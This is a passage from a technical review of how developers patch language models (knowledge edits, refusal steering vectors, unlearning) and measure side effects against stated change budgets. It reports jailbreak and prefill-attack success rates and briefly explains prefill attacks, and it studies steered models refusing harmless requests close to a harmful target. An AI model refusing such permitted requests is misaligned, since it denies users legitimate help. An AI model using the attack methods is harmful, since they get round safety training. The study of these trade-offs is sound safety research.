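Editing methods can also correct behaviour that involves more than recalling a fact. Models often write code for outdated versions of software libraries, for example by passing a setting that a newer release has removed. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a repair method for this problem called ASTRA. It finds the tokens where the model departs from a correct solution, selects neurons that can change those tokens, and solves one small set of equations to correct them all together. It repeats this up to ten times. Averaged over three models and two programming languages, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 20.1% to 66.7%,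 and a repair took 2.7 seconds.

To measure side effects, Gu and colleagues repaired models on 132 HumanEval programming problems, one at a time, starting again from the original model for each. After each repair, they gave the model the reference solutions to 32 other problems and measured how well it predicted them. They used token accuracy (the share of tokens predicted correctly), exact match (whether the whole solution agrees) and BLEU (the overlap of short sequences).

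| Model | Method | Token accuracy | Exact match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | ASTRA | −0.69 points | +0.71 points | −4.11% |
| | AlphaEdit | −3.26 points | +1.35 points | −10.77% |
| OpenCoder-8B | ASTRA | +0.45 points | +0.07 points | −0.14% |
| | AlphaEdit | −0.36 points | +0.76 points | −1.42% |
| OxCoder-9B | ASTRA | +0.81 points | +1.09 points | −2.03% |
| | AlphaEdit | −0.44 points | +1.66 points | −4.83% |

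The losses were largest on the smallest model, where ASTRA changes a larger share of the neurons. The measures often gave conflicting results for the same repairs. On the smallest model, ASTRA improved exact match but reduced token accuracy and BLEU, so a developer could make it look harmless or harmful by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

These are also net changes averaged over 132 repairs, so a few very damaging repairs could go unnoticed among many harmless ones. A developer releases one patch, so the average is only a rough guide to its side effects. The test did not run the programs that the repaired models would write for the 32 problems, and the repairs addressed general programming problems, not outdated libraries. Gu and colleagues conclude that a patch still needs a regression check before anyone accepts it.

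### What a specificity budget should specify

The choice of prompts matters most, because the same edit can look nearly harmless on one kind of prompt and very damaging on another. *UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark for knowledge editing, separates unrelated facts, other facts about the subject, and facts about the object. These three categories, plus neighbourhood prompts with and without a mention of the edit, make five groups of prompts for the antidote example.

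| Group of prompts | Example | Answer to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours that share the old object | The antidote for morphine | Naloxone |
| The same neighbours after a mention of the edit | "Acetylcysteine treats paracetamol poisoning. The antidote for morphine is" | Naloxone |
| Other facts about the subject | The organ most at risk in a paracetamol overdose | The liver |
| Facts about the new object | Another use of acetylcysteine | Loosening mucus |
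| Unrelated facts | The capital of Peru | Lima |

The developer should first remove from the test any fact that ought to change with the edit. Each group needs its own limit, because an average over all five could hide a collapse in one of them, like Llama 3's collapse on other facts about the subject. The model from before the edit also has to answer the prompts that begin with the edited statement. Otherwise, the developer will blame the edit for confusion that the extra sentence causes.

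The budget should also specify how change is measured. For facts with a reliable answer, a suitable measure is the share of questions the old model answered correctly that the edited model gets wrong. A separate, looser limit can cover changed replies to questions without an answer key. If the budget uses KL divergence, it should state the direction, the token positions and whether the figure is a sum or an average over the vocabulary.

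Finally, the budget should set a minimum success rate for the edit on paraphrases as well as the original question. Without one, the easiest way to stay within the limit would be to make an edit so weak that the model still recommends naloxone for paracetamol.

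## Steering vectors and harmless requests close to the target

A steering vector pushes a model towards a kind of behaviour, such as refusing, on every request unless the developer restricts it, whereas a knowledge edit changes what the model recalls about one subject.

### Making a refusal vector

The basic method compares requests that the model refuses with requests that it answers. The two groups may also differ in topic, and the vector can pick up that difference. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) keep the topic fixed in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. They follow each of 100 harmless instructions with 100 pairs of response openings, each made up of a refusal and a compliant opening, which gives 10,000 pairs that differ only in the opening. The vector is the direction along which the activations within these pairs differ most.

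The software adds the vector at every token of the request and the patched model's reply, usually in several layers. Canesse and colleagues, for example, steer the middle half of the layers.

### Why strength trades correction against damage

In a simplified picture, each request has a position on a line, the model refuses any request above zero, and the strength *α* sets how far the vector pushes requests up the line. Three harmful requests are at −1, −2 and −4, and three similar harmless ones are at −3, −5 and −6. A push of 2.5 makes the model refuse two of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Making it refuse the third takes a push of more than 4, which also makes it refuse the harmless request at −3. No strength can make the model refuse all three harmful requests without refusing that harmless one, because the vector moves all six by the same amount.

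Real models behave somewhat like this. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The steering strength needed to make a model refuse a harmful request rose almost linearly with the request's distance from refusal. Some harmless requests lay in the same range of distances.

Strong steering can also lower the quality of answers, perhaps because it produces activations that did not occur in training. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-7B-chat away from harmful answers at several strengths. They measured quality with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

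| Strength | Jailbreaks that worked | Prefill attacks that worked | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| 0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |

The prefill test had only 50 requests, so the first six-point drop amounts to three attacks. The loss of quality at the highest strength is much clearer.

A developer can't state a change budget as a maximum steering strength, because the scale of strengths differs between models. For vectors made in the same way, Canesse and colleagues chose a strength of 0.25 for Mistral 7B and 550 for Gemma 4B.

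### Steering only suspect requests

Most requests to a deployed model are harmless, so a developer can limit the damage by steering only those that look harmful. Lee, Padhi and colleagues call their version conditional activation steering, or CAST. They make a second vector, *c*, from examples of harmful and harmless requests, and use it as a switch:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h+\alpha v & \text{if } |\cos(h,c)|>\theta\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

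The cosine measures how closely the activation *h* lines up with *c*. A search over the training examples finds the layer and the threshold *θ* that best separate the two groups. In some layers, harmful requests line up less closely with *c* than harmless ones do, so the rule is reversed.

With CAST, a Qwen 1.5 model refused 90.7% of harmful test requests, up from 45.8%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 0% to 2.2%. But the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, so they were easy to separate from the harmful ones. Another experiment in the paper suggests that separating requests is harder when the harmless ones are closer to the target. When Lee, Padhi and colleagues used the switch to confine a model to one category of request, it worked better the more that category differed in meaning from the others.

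A switch can also be triggered wrongly by requests far from the target. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, found that CAST cut Llama 8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 81% to zero, which they attribute to the switch misclassifying the problems as harmful requests. Accuracy also fell to zero on the two other models they tested.

The opposite error is to leave harmful requests unsteered. Stickland and colleagues used a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, to decide which requests to steer at a strength of 0.5. The MT-Bench score returned to 6.53, the same as without steering. But successful jailbreaks fell only to 20.0%, compared with 19.3% when every request was steered. The classifier therefore prevented the drop in MT-Bench score but also removed most of the small reduction in jailbreaks.

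AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, has no switch. It multiplies the activation by a matrix *Δ* and adds the result:

$$h' = h+\lambda\Delta h,\qquad \Delta h_{\text{harmless}}\approx 0,\qquad \Delta h_{\text{harmful}}\approx r$$

where *r* is the refusal vector and *λ* the strength. To get the first property, the developer collects activations on many harmless requests and finds the directions that they hardly use, known as their null space. The matrix responds only to those directions. Within that limit, the developer fits it to produce *r* on harmful examples.

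Suppose an activation is two numbers, and the second is 0 for the harmless examples and 2 for the harmful ones. A matrix that responds only to the second number leaves the harmless examples unchanged and gives the harmful ones the full push. The lawnmower question is harmless, but if it shares enough wording with the pistol request to have a second number of 1.5, it gets three quarters of the push.

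AdaSteer, from Zhao and colleagues, sets the steering strength separately for each request. One term pushes the model towards refusal, more strongly the further the request lies from refusal. A second term counteracts the first if the request resembles harmless examples that the model answered.

A newer method, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), sets the steering strength for each token, so a developer can see which words triggered the steering. The paper reports better trade-offs than AlphaSteer on three models, but it measures damage to the model by accuracy on MMLU, which can miss refusals of harmless requests close to the target.

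### PatchBench and its two scores

Canesse and colleagues designed PatchBench to look for those refusals. There is nothing to repair if a model already refuses a prompt, so they first collected confirmed failures. They started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, removed duplicates and unsuitable items, and sent the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. WildGuard, an automated judge, flagged 6,380 replies as giving unsafe help. A language model ranked each model's failures by harmfulness. People then reviewed the top 200 for each model and kept 50, which gave 400 failures, each tied to the model that produced it.

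For each failure, another language model wrote 19 harmful variants of the original prompt and ten harmless prompts close to it. The harmful variants are ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar. Five of the harmless prompts keep the original's structure, and the other five reuse its alarming words.

Canesse and colleagues call the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses its harmful-neighbour correction score, and the share of harmless prompts that it does not refuse its benign-neighbour preservation score. With 50 failures, they test each model on 1,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

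Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods on four models. In the table, the first figure under each model is the change in benign-neighbour preservation and the second is the change in MMLU accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused, average | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | | | | |
| Steering every request | 90.2% | −31.8 / −20.8 | −36.0 / −21.6 | −49.3 / −6.2 | −70.4 / −17.2 |
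| CAST | 72.5% | −16.2 / −3.4 | −7.8 / −1.2 | −26.3 / −0.07 | −22.0 / −0.5 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | −4.4 / −4.9 | −3.4 / −10.3 | −23.3 / −2.5 | −4.0 / −10.2 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | −14.2 / −2.5 | −3.2 / −11.9 | −31.8 / −5.8 | −12.1 / −4.0 |

With CAST, Llama 8B lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, but the share of benign neighbours (harmless requests close to the target) it answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. A developer who checked only MMLU would release a patch that blocks more than a quarter of these requests. With AlphaSteer, Mistral 7B lost 3.4 points on benign neighbours and 10.3 on MMLU, so testing only on benign neighbours would miss the larger loss.

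Neither score can replace the other. Across the 12 combinations of the three selective methods and four models, a larger loss on neighbours tended to go with a smaller loss on MMLU (rank correlation of about −0.65). The 12 results are not independent, so this pattern may not hold for other methods or models. Still, a developer needs a separate limit for each score, however harmful they consider a false refusal.

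The designs of the two methods may explain the pattern. CAST's switch mostly stays off during the exam because exam questions differ greatly from a weapons request, but it comes on for some of the neighbours. AlphaSteer applies some steering to any request that differs from its harmless examples. Those examples came from two collections of instructions and questions for chatbots, and exam questions may differ from them enough for the steering to affect the answers. The experiment did not test either explanation.

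### Refusing a word or a form

Canesse and colleagues distinguish two kinds of over-refusal. In lexical over-refusal, the patched model refuses a harmless request because the request contains an alarming word. In structural over-refusal, the model refuses because the request has the same form as the harmful one. After the pistol patch, refusing a question about the history of pistols would be lexical. Refusing the lawnmower question, which asks how to make a machine quieter with household materials, would be structural.

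Methods with similar total losses can have different kinds of loss. On Llama 8B, AlphaSteer's loss was mostly structural, while AdaSteer also refused many requests because of their wording. CAST lost more on structure with Llama 8B and more on wording with Gemma 4B. Steering every request caused heavy losses of both kinds on several models.

The distinction may partly explain why AlphaSteer did so well in its developers' test. Sheng and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble unsafe ones. Many of them do so because they contain an alarming word, so the test would miss most structural refusals. Llama 8B fully answered 92.4% of the questions before the patch and 91.2% after it, a loss of 1.2 points, compared with 23.3 points on PatchBench.

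This can't be the whole explanation, because AdaSteer shows a similar gap. Zhao and colleagues reported that it raised Llama 8B's score on two over-refusal tests, one of them XSTest, from 94.4% to 97.85%. On PatchBench, the share of benign neighbours the model answered fell from 97.1% to 65.3%, and many of the losses were lexical. Canesse and colleagues also fitted both methods to different examples and chose their own steering strengths, which may account for some of the difference. A developer should therefore test the exact patch it plans to release on harmless requests close to the failure the patch is meant to fix, and record the two kinds of refusal separately.

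### How far to trust the neighbour scores

The choice of test prompts can change which method scores higher. When Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write the prompts instead of Mistral Large, CAST's preservation score on Llama 8B fell from 70.8% to 60.6%, while AdaSteer's rose from 65.3% to 70.4%. The methods' ranking by average score across all four models stayed the same, but a developer usually patches one model. Under a limit of 30 points lost, CAST would pass with the first set of prompts and fail with the second. The budget should therefore specify the exact prompts as well as the procedure for writing them.

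Errors by the judge, WildGuard, are a smaller problem. Its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 92.6% of 202 replies. It missed 11 of the 78 real refusals and wrongly labelled four of the 124 other replies as refusals, so the true losses on harmless requests close to the target are probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

Results on one model may not carry over to another. On each of the four much smaller models, AlphaSteer preserved far more benign neighbours than steering every request did. On Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, AlphaSteer preserved 74.8% and steering every request preserved 94.5%. But steering every request also made Llama-4-Scout refuse fewer harmful prompts, 62.5% compared with 79.7% under AlphaSteer. As with knowledge edits, a preservation score means little without the success rate.

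Each method also used broad sets of harmful examples to make one general patch per model, which Canesse and colleagues then tested on harmless requests close to 50 failures. A patch for a single failure might do less damage to the model's responses to such requests, but a developer with many of these patches would have to check how they interact.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

Stickland and colleagues proposed an early way to reduce the damage, which they call KL-then-steer. Before using any vector, the developer fine-tunes the model so that steering has little effect on ordinary requests. The training minimises

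$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\text{KL}\big(M'_{v}(x)\,\|\,M(x)\big)\Big]$$

where *M* is the old model without steering, *M*′ᵥ is the new model with vector *v* added, and *x* is an ordinary request. The vectors and their strengths vary at random during training, and one batch in eight has no steering, which helps preserve the model's normal behaviour.

This retraining could in principle teach the model to ignore steering altogether. Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreaks, which they attribute to jailbreaks looking unlike the ordinary requests used in training. At a steering strength of 0.5, the retrained model scored 6.43 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.05 for the old model under the same steering. Jailbreaks succeeded 17.7% of the time on the retrained model and 19.3% on the old one.

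The paper's headline result is that steering combined with a second fine-tune, on pairs of better and worse answers, cut successful jailbreaks by 44% with helpfulness almost unchanged. That figure doesn't exactly match the published tables, where two versions of the combination cut jailbreaks by 33% and 48%, with MT-Bench scores of 6.30 and 6.10. Steering the retrained model alone cut them by 13%.

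The method may work because its training doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, which look unusual. If so, the training may not carry over to harmless requests that look like jailbreaks either, and the model would still refuse them under steering. MT-Bench contains few such requests, so it can't show whether this happens. The retraining also changes the model's weights, and a developer would have to count its side effects towards the budget.

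### Choosing the least disruptive change

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, leave the weights alone and choose the change to the activations more carefully. Their method, COAST, fixes how closely the new activation *x* must line up with the steering direction *d*. Among all the activations that meet this condition, it looks for the one that minimises

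$$(x-h)^{\top}\Sigma\,(x-h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d^{\top}x=a,\ \|x\|=1$$

Here *a* is the required alignment, and the method rescales activations to length 1 during the calculation. The matrix *Σ* is an average over activations from ordinary text, and it increases the penalty for changes in directions that the model uses heavily. If the average squared activation is 9 in one direction and 1 in another, the same shift carries nine times the penalty in the first.

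At equal steering success, COAST was up to 20% more accurate on general tests than adding a vector in the usual way. Most of that gain seems to come from preserving the length of the activation, not from the weighting. Slerp, a simpler method that rotates the activation towards *d* without changing its length, came within about 0.3 points of COAST's average accuracy on all four models. The tests had only 100 questions per subject, too few for such a small gap to mean much. COAST slowed the models by 0.9% to 4.0%.

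On Qwen2.5-14B, the weighted change predicted accuracy closely, with a correlation below −0.9 on each of six tests. But the comparison included many steering strengths, and stronger steering should both increase the change and lower accuracy. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the measure can identify the safer of two patches that steer equally strongly.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested COAST by steering models to comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them. A safety patch does the reverse, and the tests included no harmless requests close to the target. *FishBack* (2026) solves the related problem of minimising change in the model's predictions instead of its activations. That is closer to what a change budget limits, though a small average change can still include new refusals near the target.

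### Effects on other behaviour

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that steering a model for a harmless purpose, such as tidier formatting, can weaken its refusals. A change budget must therefore cover safety behaviour as well as usefulness.

The effects can spread much further. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and had a language model score the replies for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and admitting uncertainty. Each vector changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. The number of other behaviours changed varied widely with the target. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36, while steering towards detecting harmful intent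 changed nine.

Some developers look for such effects by checking how similar a new vector is to the refusal vector. Ong and colleagues found that low similarity is no evidence of safety. The similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one is applied, but the side effects often differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit more uncertainty, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

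Their own forecasts, which require no steering, correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. That is useful for deciding which behaviours to test first, but about a quarter of the predictions were wrong, so the developer still has to run the patched model.

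## Unlearning and the retain set as a stated limit

A developer can apply a steering vector only to suspect requests, but unlearning changes the weights that a model uses for every request. However, unlearning tracks side effects throughout training by measuring the model's performance on the retain set, and the developer can set a limit on that measure in advance.

### Two losses and a weight

A loss is a number that training is meant to lower. For a language model it is usually the cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p* over the tokens of a text, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. The retain loss, *L_r*, is the cross-entropy on the retain set, the text the model should still predict well, so it rises as those predictions get worse. Lowering the forget loss, *L_f*, makes the model worse on the forget set. In gradient ascent, *L_f* is the negative of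 the cross-entropy on the forget set.

Most methods minimise a weighted sum of the two:

$$\min_\theta\ L_f(\theta)+\lambda L_r(\theta)$$

The weight *λ* sets the trade-off between the retain loss and the forget loss, but it doesn't limit how far the retain loss may rise. With *λ* = 1, a rise of 0.5 in the retain loss is acceptable whenever the forget loss falls by more than 0.5. Under gradient ascent the forget loss has no lower bound, so the formula doesn't define a point at which training should stop.

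The two aims also conflict during training. In *BLUR*, Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025) tracked a common method with a weight of 1 as it removed news articles from Llama 2 7B. Changes that would lower one loss mostly worked against the other, and training alternated between improving one and improving the other. Weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 2 gave similar results. A developer who picks a weight therefore learns how much collateral change it causes only after training.

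### A limit in place of the weight

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, replace the price with a limit:

$$\min_\theta\ L_f(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_r(\theta)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=(1+\alpha)\,L_r(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

They call *ε* a "retention budget", and it has all four parts of a change budget. The kind of change is a rise in loss, the inputs are the retain set, the point of comparison is the old model, and the number is *α*.

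The training enforces the limit through a weight that moves:

1. The developer measures the old model's retain loss and calculates *ε*.
2. The model trains for a while on the weighted sum, with *λ* fixed.
3. After that, each training step on a small batch of data also updates the weight, which can't go below zero:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(L_r-\varepsilon)\big)$$

Suppose the old retain loss is 2.0 and *α* is 0.05, so the limit is 2.1. Suppose also that *λ* is currently 1 and the step size *η* is 5. A batch with a retain loss of 2.3 is 0.2 over the limit, so *λ* rises to 2 and the retain loss counts twice as much in the next step. If the next batch has a loss of 2.0, *λ* falls to 1.5. If the loss stays below the limit for long enough, *λ* reaches zero, and the retain set has no effect on training until the loss exceeds the limit again.

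Entesari and colleagues also use a forget loss that can't fall below zero, which it reaches when the model rates every possible next token as equally likely. As a side effect, the model's replies about the forgotten material become incoherent, whereas a safety team might prefer a refusal.

The limit is less strict in practice than in the formula. The supporting theory assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have, and each update of *λ* uses only one batch. When the method removed news articles from Llama 2 7B, the model's word-overlap score against correct answers to questions about the retained articles fell from 0.555 to 0.397. All four rival methods with a fixed weight preserved more knowledge of the retained articles but removed less of what they were meant to remove. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the method slightly raised the score for retained articles.

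The fall may have happened because training ended with the retain loss above the limit, or because the answers got worse even though the loss stayed within it. A developer can tell which by measuring the finished model's loss on the whole retain set, and should do so before reporting that a patch kept to its limit.

### What a retain loss of 2.1 allows

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.1 raises perplexity from 7.39 to 8.17, or by 10.5%. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next token falls from 13.5% to 12.2%.

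This only works if the loss is an average over tokens. Entesari and colleagues sum the loss over all the tokens in a response. If 2.0 were the total for a 20-token answer, the loss per token would rise from 0.100 to 0.105, and perplexity would rise by only 0.5%.

A percentage limit is also looser on text the model already predicts poorly. With *α* at 0.05, perplexity may rise by 1% on text with an old loss of 0.2, but by 16% on text with an old loss of 3.0. Stating the limit as an absolute rise in loss per token avoids this.

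Neither form limits how many answers change. Suppose the retain set has 1,000 texts of equal length. A limit of 2.1 lets the loss on every text rise by 0.1, which users might never notice. It also lets the loss rise by 10 on ten texts and stay the same on the other 990, which would typically cut the probability of each correct token in those ten texts by a factor of about 22,000. The patch would pass even though the model would probably write nonsense on those ten subjects.

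Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on the forget set in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*. In one experiment, the average loss on the forgotten items held steady while accuracy on them rose. For example, if four forgotten items each have a loss of 4 and further training changes the losses to 0, 0, 8 and 8, the average is still 4, but the model has relearned half of the items. They therefore penalise changes in the whole distribution of losses, using the Wasserstein-2 distance. This is the root mean square of the differences between the sorted old and new losses, which is 4 in this example.

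A similar penalty on the retain set would catch the ten ruined subjects, but it would miss two texts that swapped losses, because it compares sorted losses. For a change budget, it is simpler to count the texts whose loss rises by more than a set amount.

### Fixing the amount of forgetting

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, reverse the two roles. They minimise the retain loss and require a minimum of forgetting:

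$$\min_\theta\ L_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{CE}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\ge\tau$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy on the forget set, so a higher value means the model has forgotten more. The weight that changes during training is now on the forgetting term. It rises while the model still predicts the forget set too well and falls once the cross-entropy passes *τ*. When the weight reaches zero, training only lowers the retain loss, whereas Entesari's method continues to make the model forget for as long as the retain set allows.

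Choi and colleagues tested this on models that had learned about invented authors and then had to forget 1% of them. They also asked about real authors, whom the models were supposed to remember. The share of correct answers on real authors fell from 81.4% to 71.4% with SAUL, and to 41.4% with SAUL without the moving weight. It was 62.0% with Entesari's method, but the two methods are not directly comparable, because Entesari's model still answered 8.3% of the questions it was meant to forget, while SAUL's answered almost none.

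Neither design ensures both enough forgetting and limited side effects. A model patched under Entesari's limit may forget too little to be safe. SAUL does not cap collateral change, and a ten-point loss on real authors could exceed many budgets. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that forgetting should take priority, since people usually turn to unlearning when leaving the information in place is unacceptable. That is a good reason to put forgetting first during training, but it doesn't justify releasing the resulting model regardless of its side effects. As with a knowledge edit, the finished model has to meet both a minimum for the fix and a maximum for the side effects.

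The minimum is hard to set as well. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold may depend on the data, the model and the measure. It also has to hold when the questions are reworded. When Choi and colleagues paraphrased the questions meant to be forgotten, the model unlearned with Entesari's method answered 36.7% of them correctly, up from 8.3% with the original wording.

### What a retain set can certify

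A low retain loss is evidence that the model's behaviour on the retain set has been preserved. If the developer measures the loss on fresh examples from the same source, it is also evidence about similar text. It may be very weak evidence about knowledge just outside what the retain set covers.

Dolgova and Stich prove a case of this for logistic regression. They give the deleted examples random labels and train on them together with all the retained examples. In the long run, the model agrees on average with a retrained model on every retained example, but it may differ on a new one. The features of a new example can be split into a part built from retained examples and a part built from deleted ones, and the unlearned model loses whatever the second part contributed. If the retrained model would give the example a score of 3.0, with 0.8 of it from the deleted part, the unlearned model gives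 2.2, even though it shows no error on the retain set.

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding in language models. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the old model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set does not contain the answer. The researchers used three methods to remove 50 harmful texts, on subjects such as drugs and weapons, from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The retain set was TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test for common misconceptions. They then had a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the harmful texts, and filtered these down to 161. An automated judge scored the answers from 1 to 10.

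| Method | TruthfulQA (the retain set) | MMLU | Harmless questions near the target | Share of these with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.0% | 53.5% | 7.3 | 0% |
| LLMU | 60.7% | 51.2% | 3.5 | 38.5% |
| GAKL | 58.1% | 51.6% | 2.3 | 75.2% |
| NPOGD | 57.5% | 53.6% | 3.7 | 31.7% |

A developer who had set a limit on lost TruthfulQA accuracy would have recorded an improvement each time. But scores on MT-Bench, another standard benchmark, fell from 6.7 to between 5.1 and 6.0, which should have prompted a closer look.

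They were less informative for a fourth method, RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on forget texts and holds them steady on retain texts. Ko and colleagues tested a public model that had unlearned hazardous biology through RMU. Its MMLU score fell by 1.1 points and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.26 to 6.96, but its answers to 48 of 105 harmless questions near the target got the lowest score. The model couldn't coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and other sciences.

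Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for questions that the unlearned model would fail, and kept only complete failures. Of the 75 questions in the final set for RMU, 74 got the lowest score, which is the 98.7% in the paper's abstract. This shows that such questions exist, some of them well away from the unlearning target, but not how often users would ask one.

The problem may extend to models that process images. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of holes in their text answers and raises the untested possibility that unlearning pictures of weapons could impair recognition of tools or sports equipment.

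### How damage falls with distance

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured damage at three distances from the forget set. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. After making a model unlearn one set, they tested it on that set, on other passages about the same subject, and on the other nine subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B with gradient ascent, they also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages.

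| Passages tested | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 points |
| Same subject | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 points |
| Other subjects | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 points |

Most of the decline in collateral damage with distance happens right at the edge of the forget set. Beyond that edge, accuracy drops only slightly less on other subjects than on the same subject. Gradient ascent was run without a retain loss, so these figures show the damage without that protection. Two gentler methods raised perplexity much less, but damage still fell with distance on average. *GONE* (2026) describes the same pattern for individual facts. Those most similar to the target in the model's internal representations changed most, while the overall score held up.

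The table also shows that perplexity tracks correct answers only loosely. Perplexity on other subjects more than doubled, but accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. The 10.5% rise in perplexity in the worked example is much smaller, but results from one model and one method aren't enough to predict how much accuracy would change with it.

To compare runs that forget different amounts, Su and colleagues define a collateral damage ratio:

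$$\rho=\frac{\ln\big(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\big)}{\ln\big(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\big)}$$

PPL is perplexity, *f* is the forget set and *e* is any other set. Since the logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, *ρ* is the rise in loss on the other set divided by the rise on the forget set. A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means that loss rose as much on the other set as on the forget set. Using the averages in the table, *ρ* is about 0.78 for the same subject and 0.52 for other subjects.

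The ratio can show whether a limit allows enough forgetting for the fix to work. If *ρ* is 0.5 and the loss on other text may rise by 0.1, the loss on the dangerous text can rise by only 0.2, which raises its perplexity by 22%. The model would probably keep most of the dangerous knowledge. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that *ρ* stays constant as forgetting increases. The ratio can't replace a limit, because strong forgetting can cause serious damage even when *ρ* is low.

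Su and colleagues also tried to predict *ρ* before any unlearning, using 80 features such as the lengths of the texts and the distance between the average meanings of the two sets, which was the most informative single feature. For subjects the predictor had not seen, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage reached 0.93 for gradient ascent and was at least 0.51 for the hardest of the three methods. A separate comparison in the paper, described as following the same procedure, gives only 0.54 to 0.59 for Llama with all three methods, so it is unclear how well the prediction works. It may help a developer decide which neighbours to test first. The predictor must also be trained on earlier unlearning runs, 90 in this case, so it would mostly suit a developer who unlearns often.

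### Why some damage may be unavoidable

If a model uses the same internal features for two subjects, removing one is likely to damage the other. Researchers call this overlap entanglement. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested the effect of entanglement by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

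They trained six small models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. They restricted biology articles to changing only a small reserved section of the network, for a share of the training steps that ranged from none in the first model to all in the last. The longer this restriction applied, the less the model's representations of biology overlapped with those of other subjects. They then removed biology from all six models with three unlearning methods.

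When the loss on biology had risen by 0.4 in each model, the least entangled models had about a quarter of the retain damage of the most entangled one under two of the methods. Under the third, the damage was lower by a factor of about 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues point out that the special training may have changed more than entanglement. The models are also far smaller than commercial ones. Still, this evidence is more direct than that from earlier comparisons, which varied the data or the method. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), one of those comparisons, estimates that unlearning is about 50% harder when the forget and retain data are similar in meaning.

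The same limit can therefore be easy to meet for one model and out of reach for another. Suppose a given amount of forgetting raises the retain loss by 0.04 in one model and 0.16 in a more entangled one. With a limit of 0.1, the first patch passes and the second fails. The developer can't go back and train a deployed model to be less entangled, so they can either make it forget less, accept more damage, or use a different fix, such as a filter on requests.

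Before raising the limit, though, the developer should try another unlearning method, because damage that looks unavoidable may come from the method. In the same experiment, retain losses under RMU were about a hundred times smaller than under the method that showed the weakest effect. This difference was much larger than any between models.

### Choosing the retain set and keeping a test apart

Wybitul and colleagues found that unlearning reduced performance in medicine, chemistry and earth science more than in subjects further from biology. The retain data contained no articles on these neighbouring subjects, so including some may be part of the remedy.

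Bushipaka et al. (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, describe three kinds of neighbour, using the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi as the person to forget. Direct neighbours are people and things closely connected to Varchi. Indirect neighbours are similar to him but not connected, such as other Italian historians of the period. Syntactic neighbours are questions in the same form, so forgetting when Varchi was born might affect the answer to when Donald Trump was born. The lawnmower question is a syntactic neighbour for the pistol patch. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, sample retain examples more often the closer they are to the forget set.

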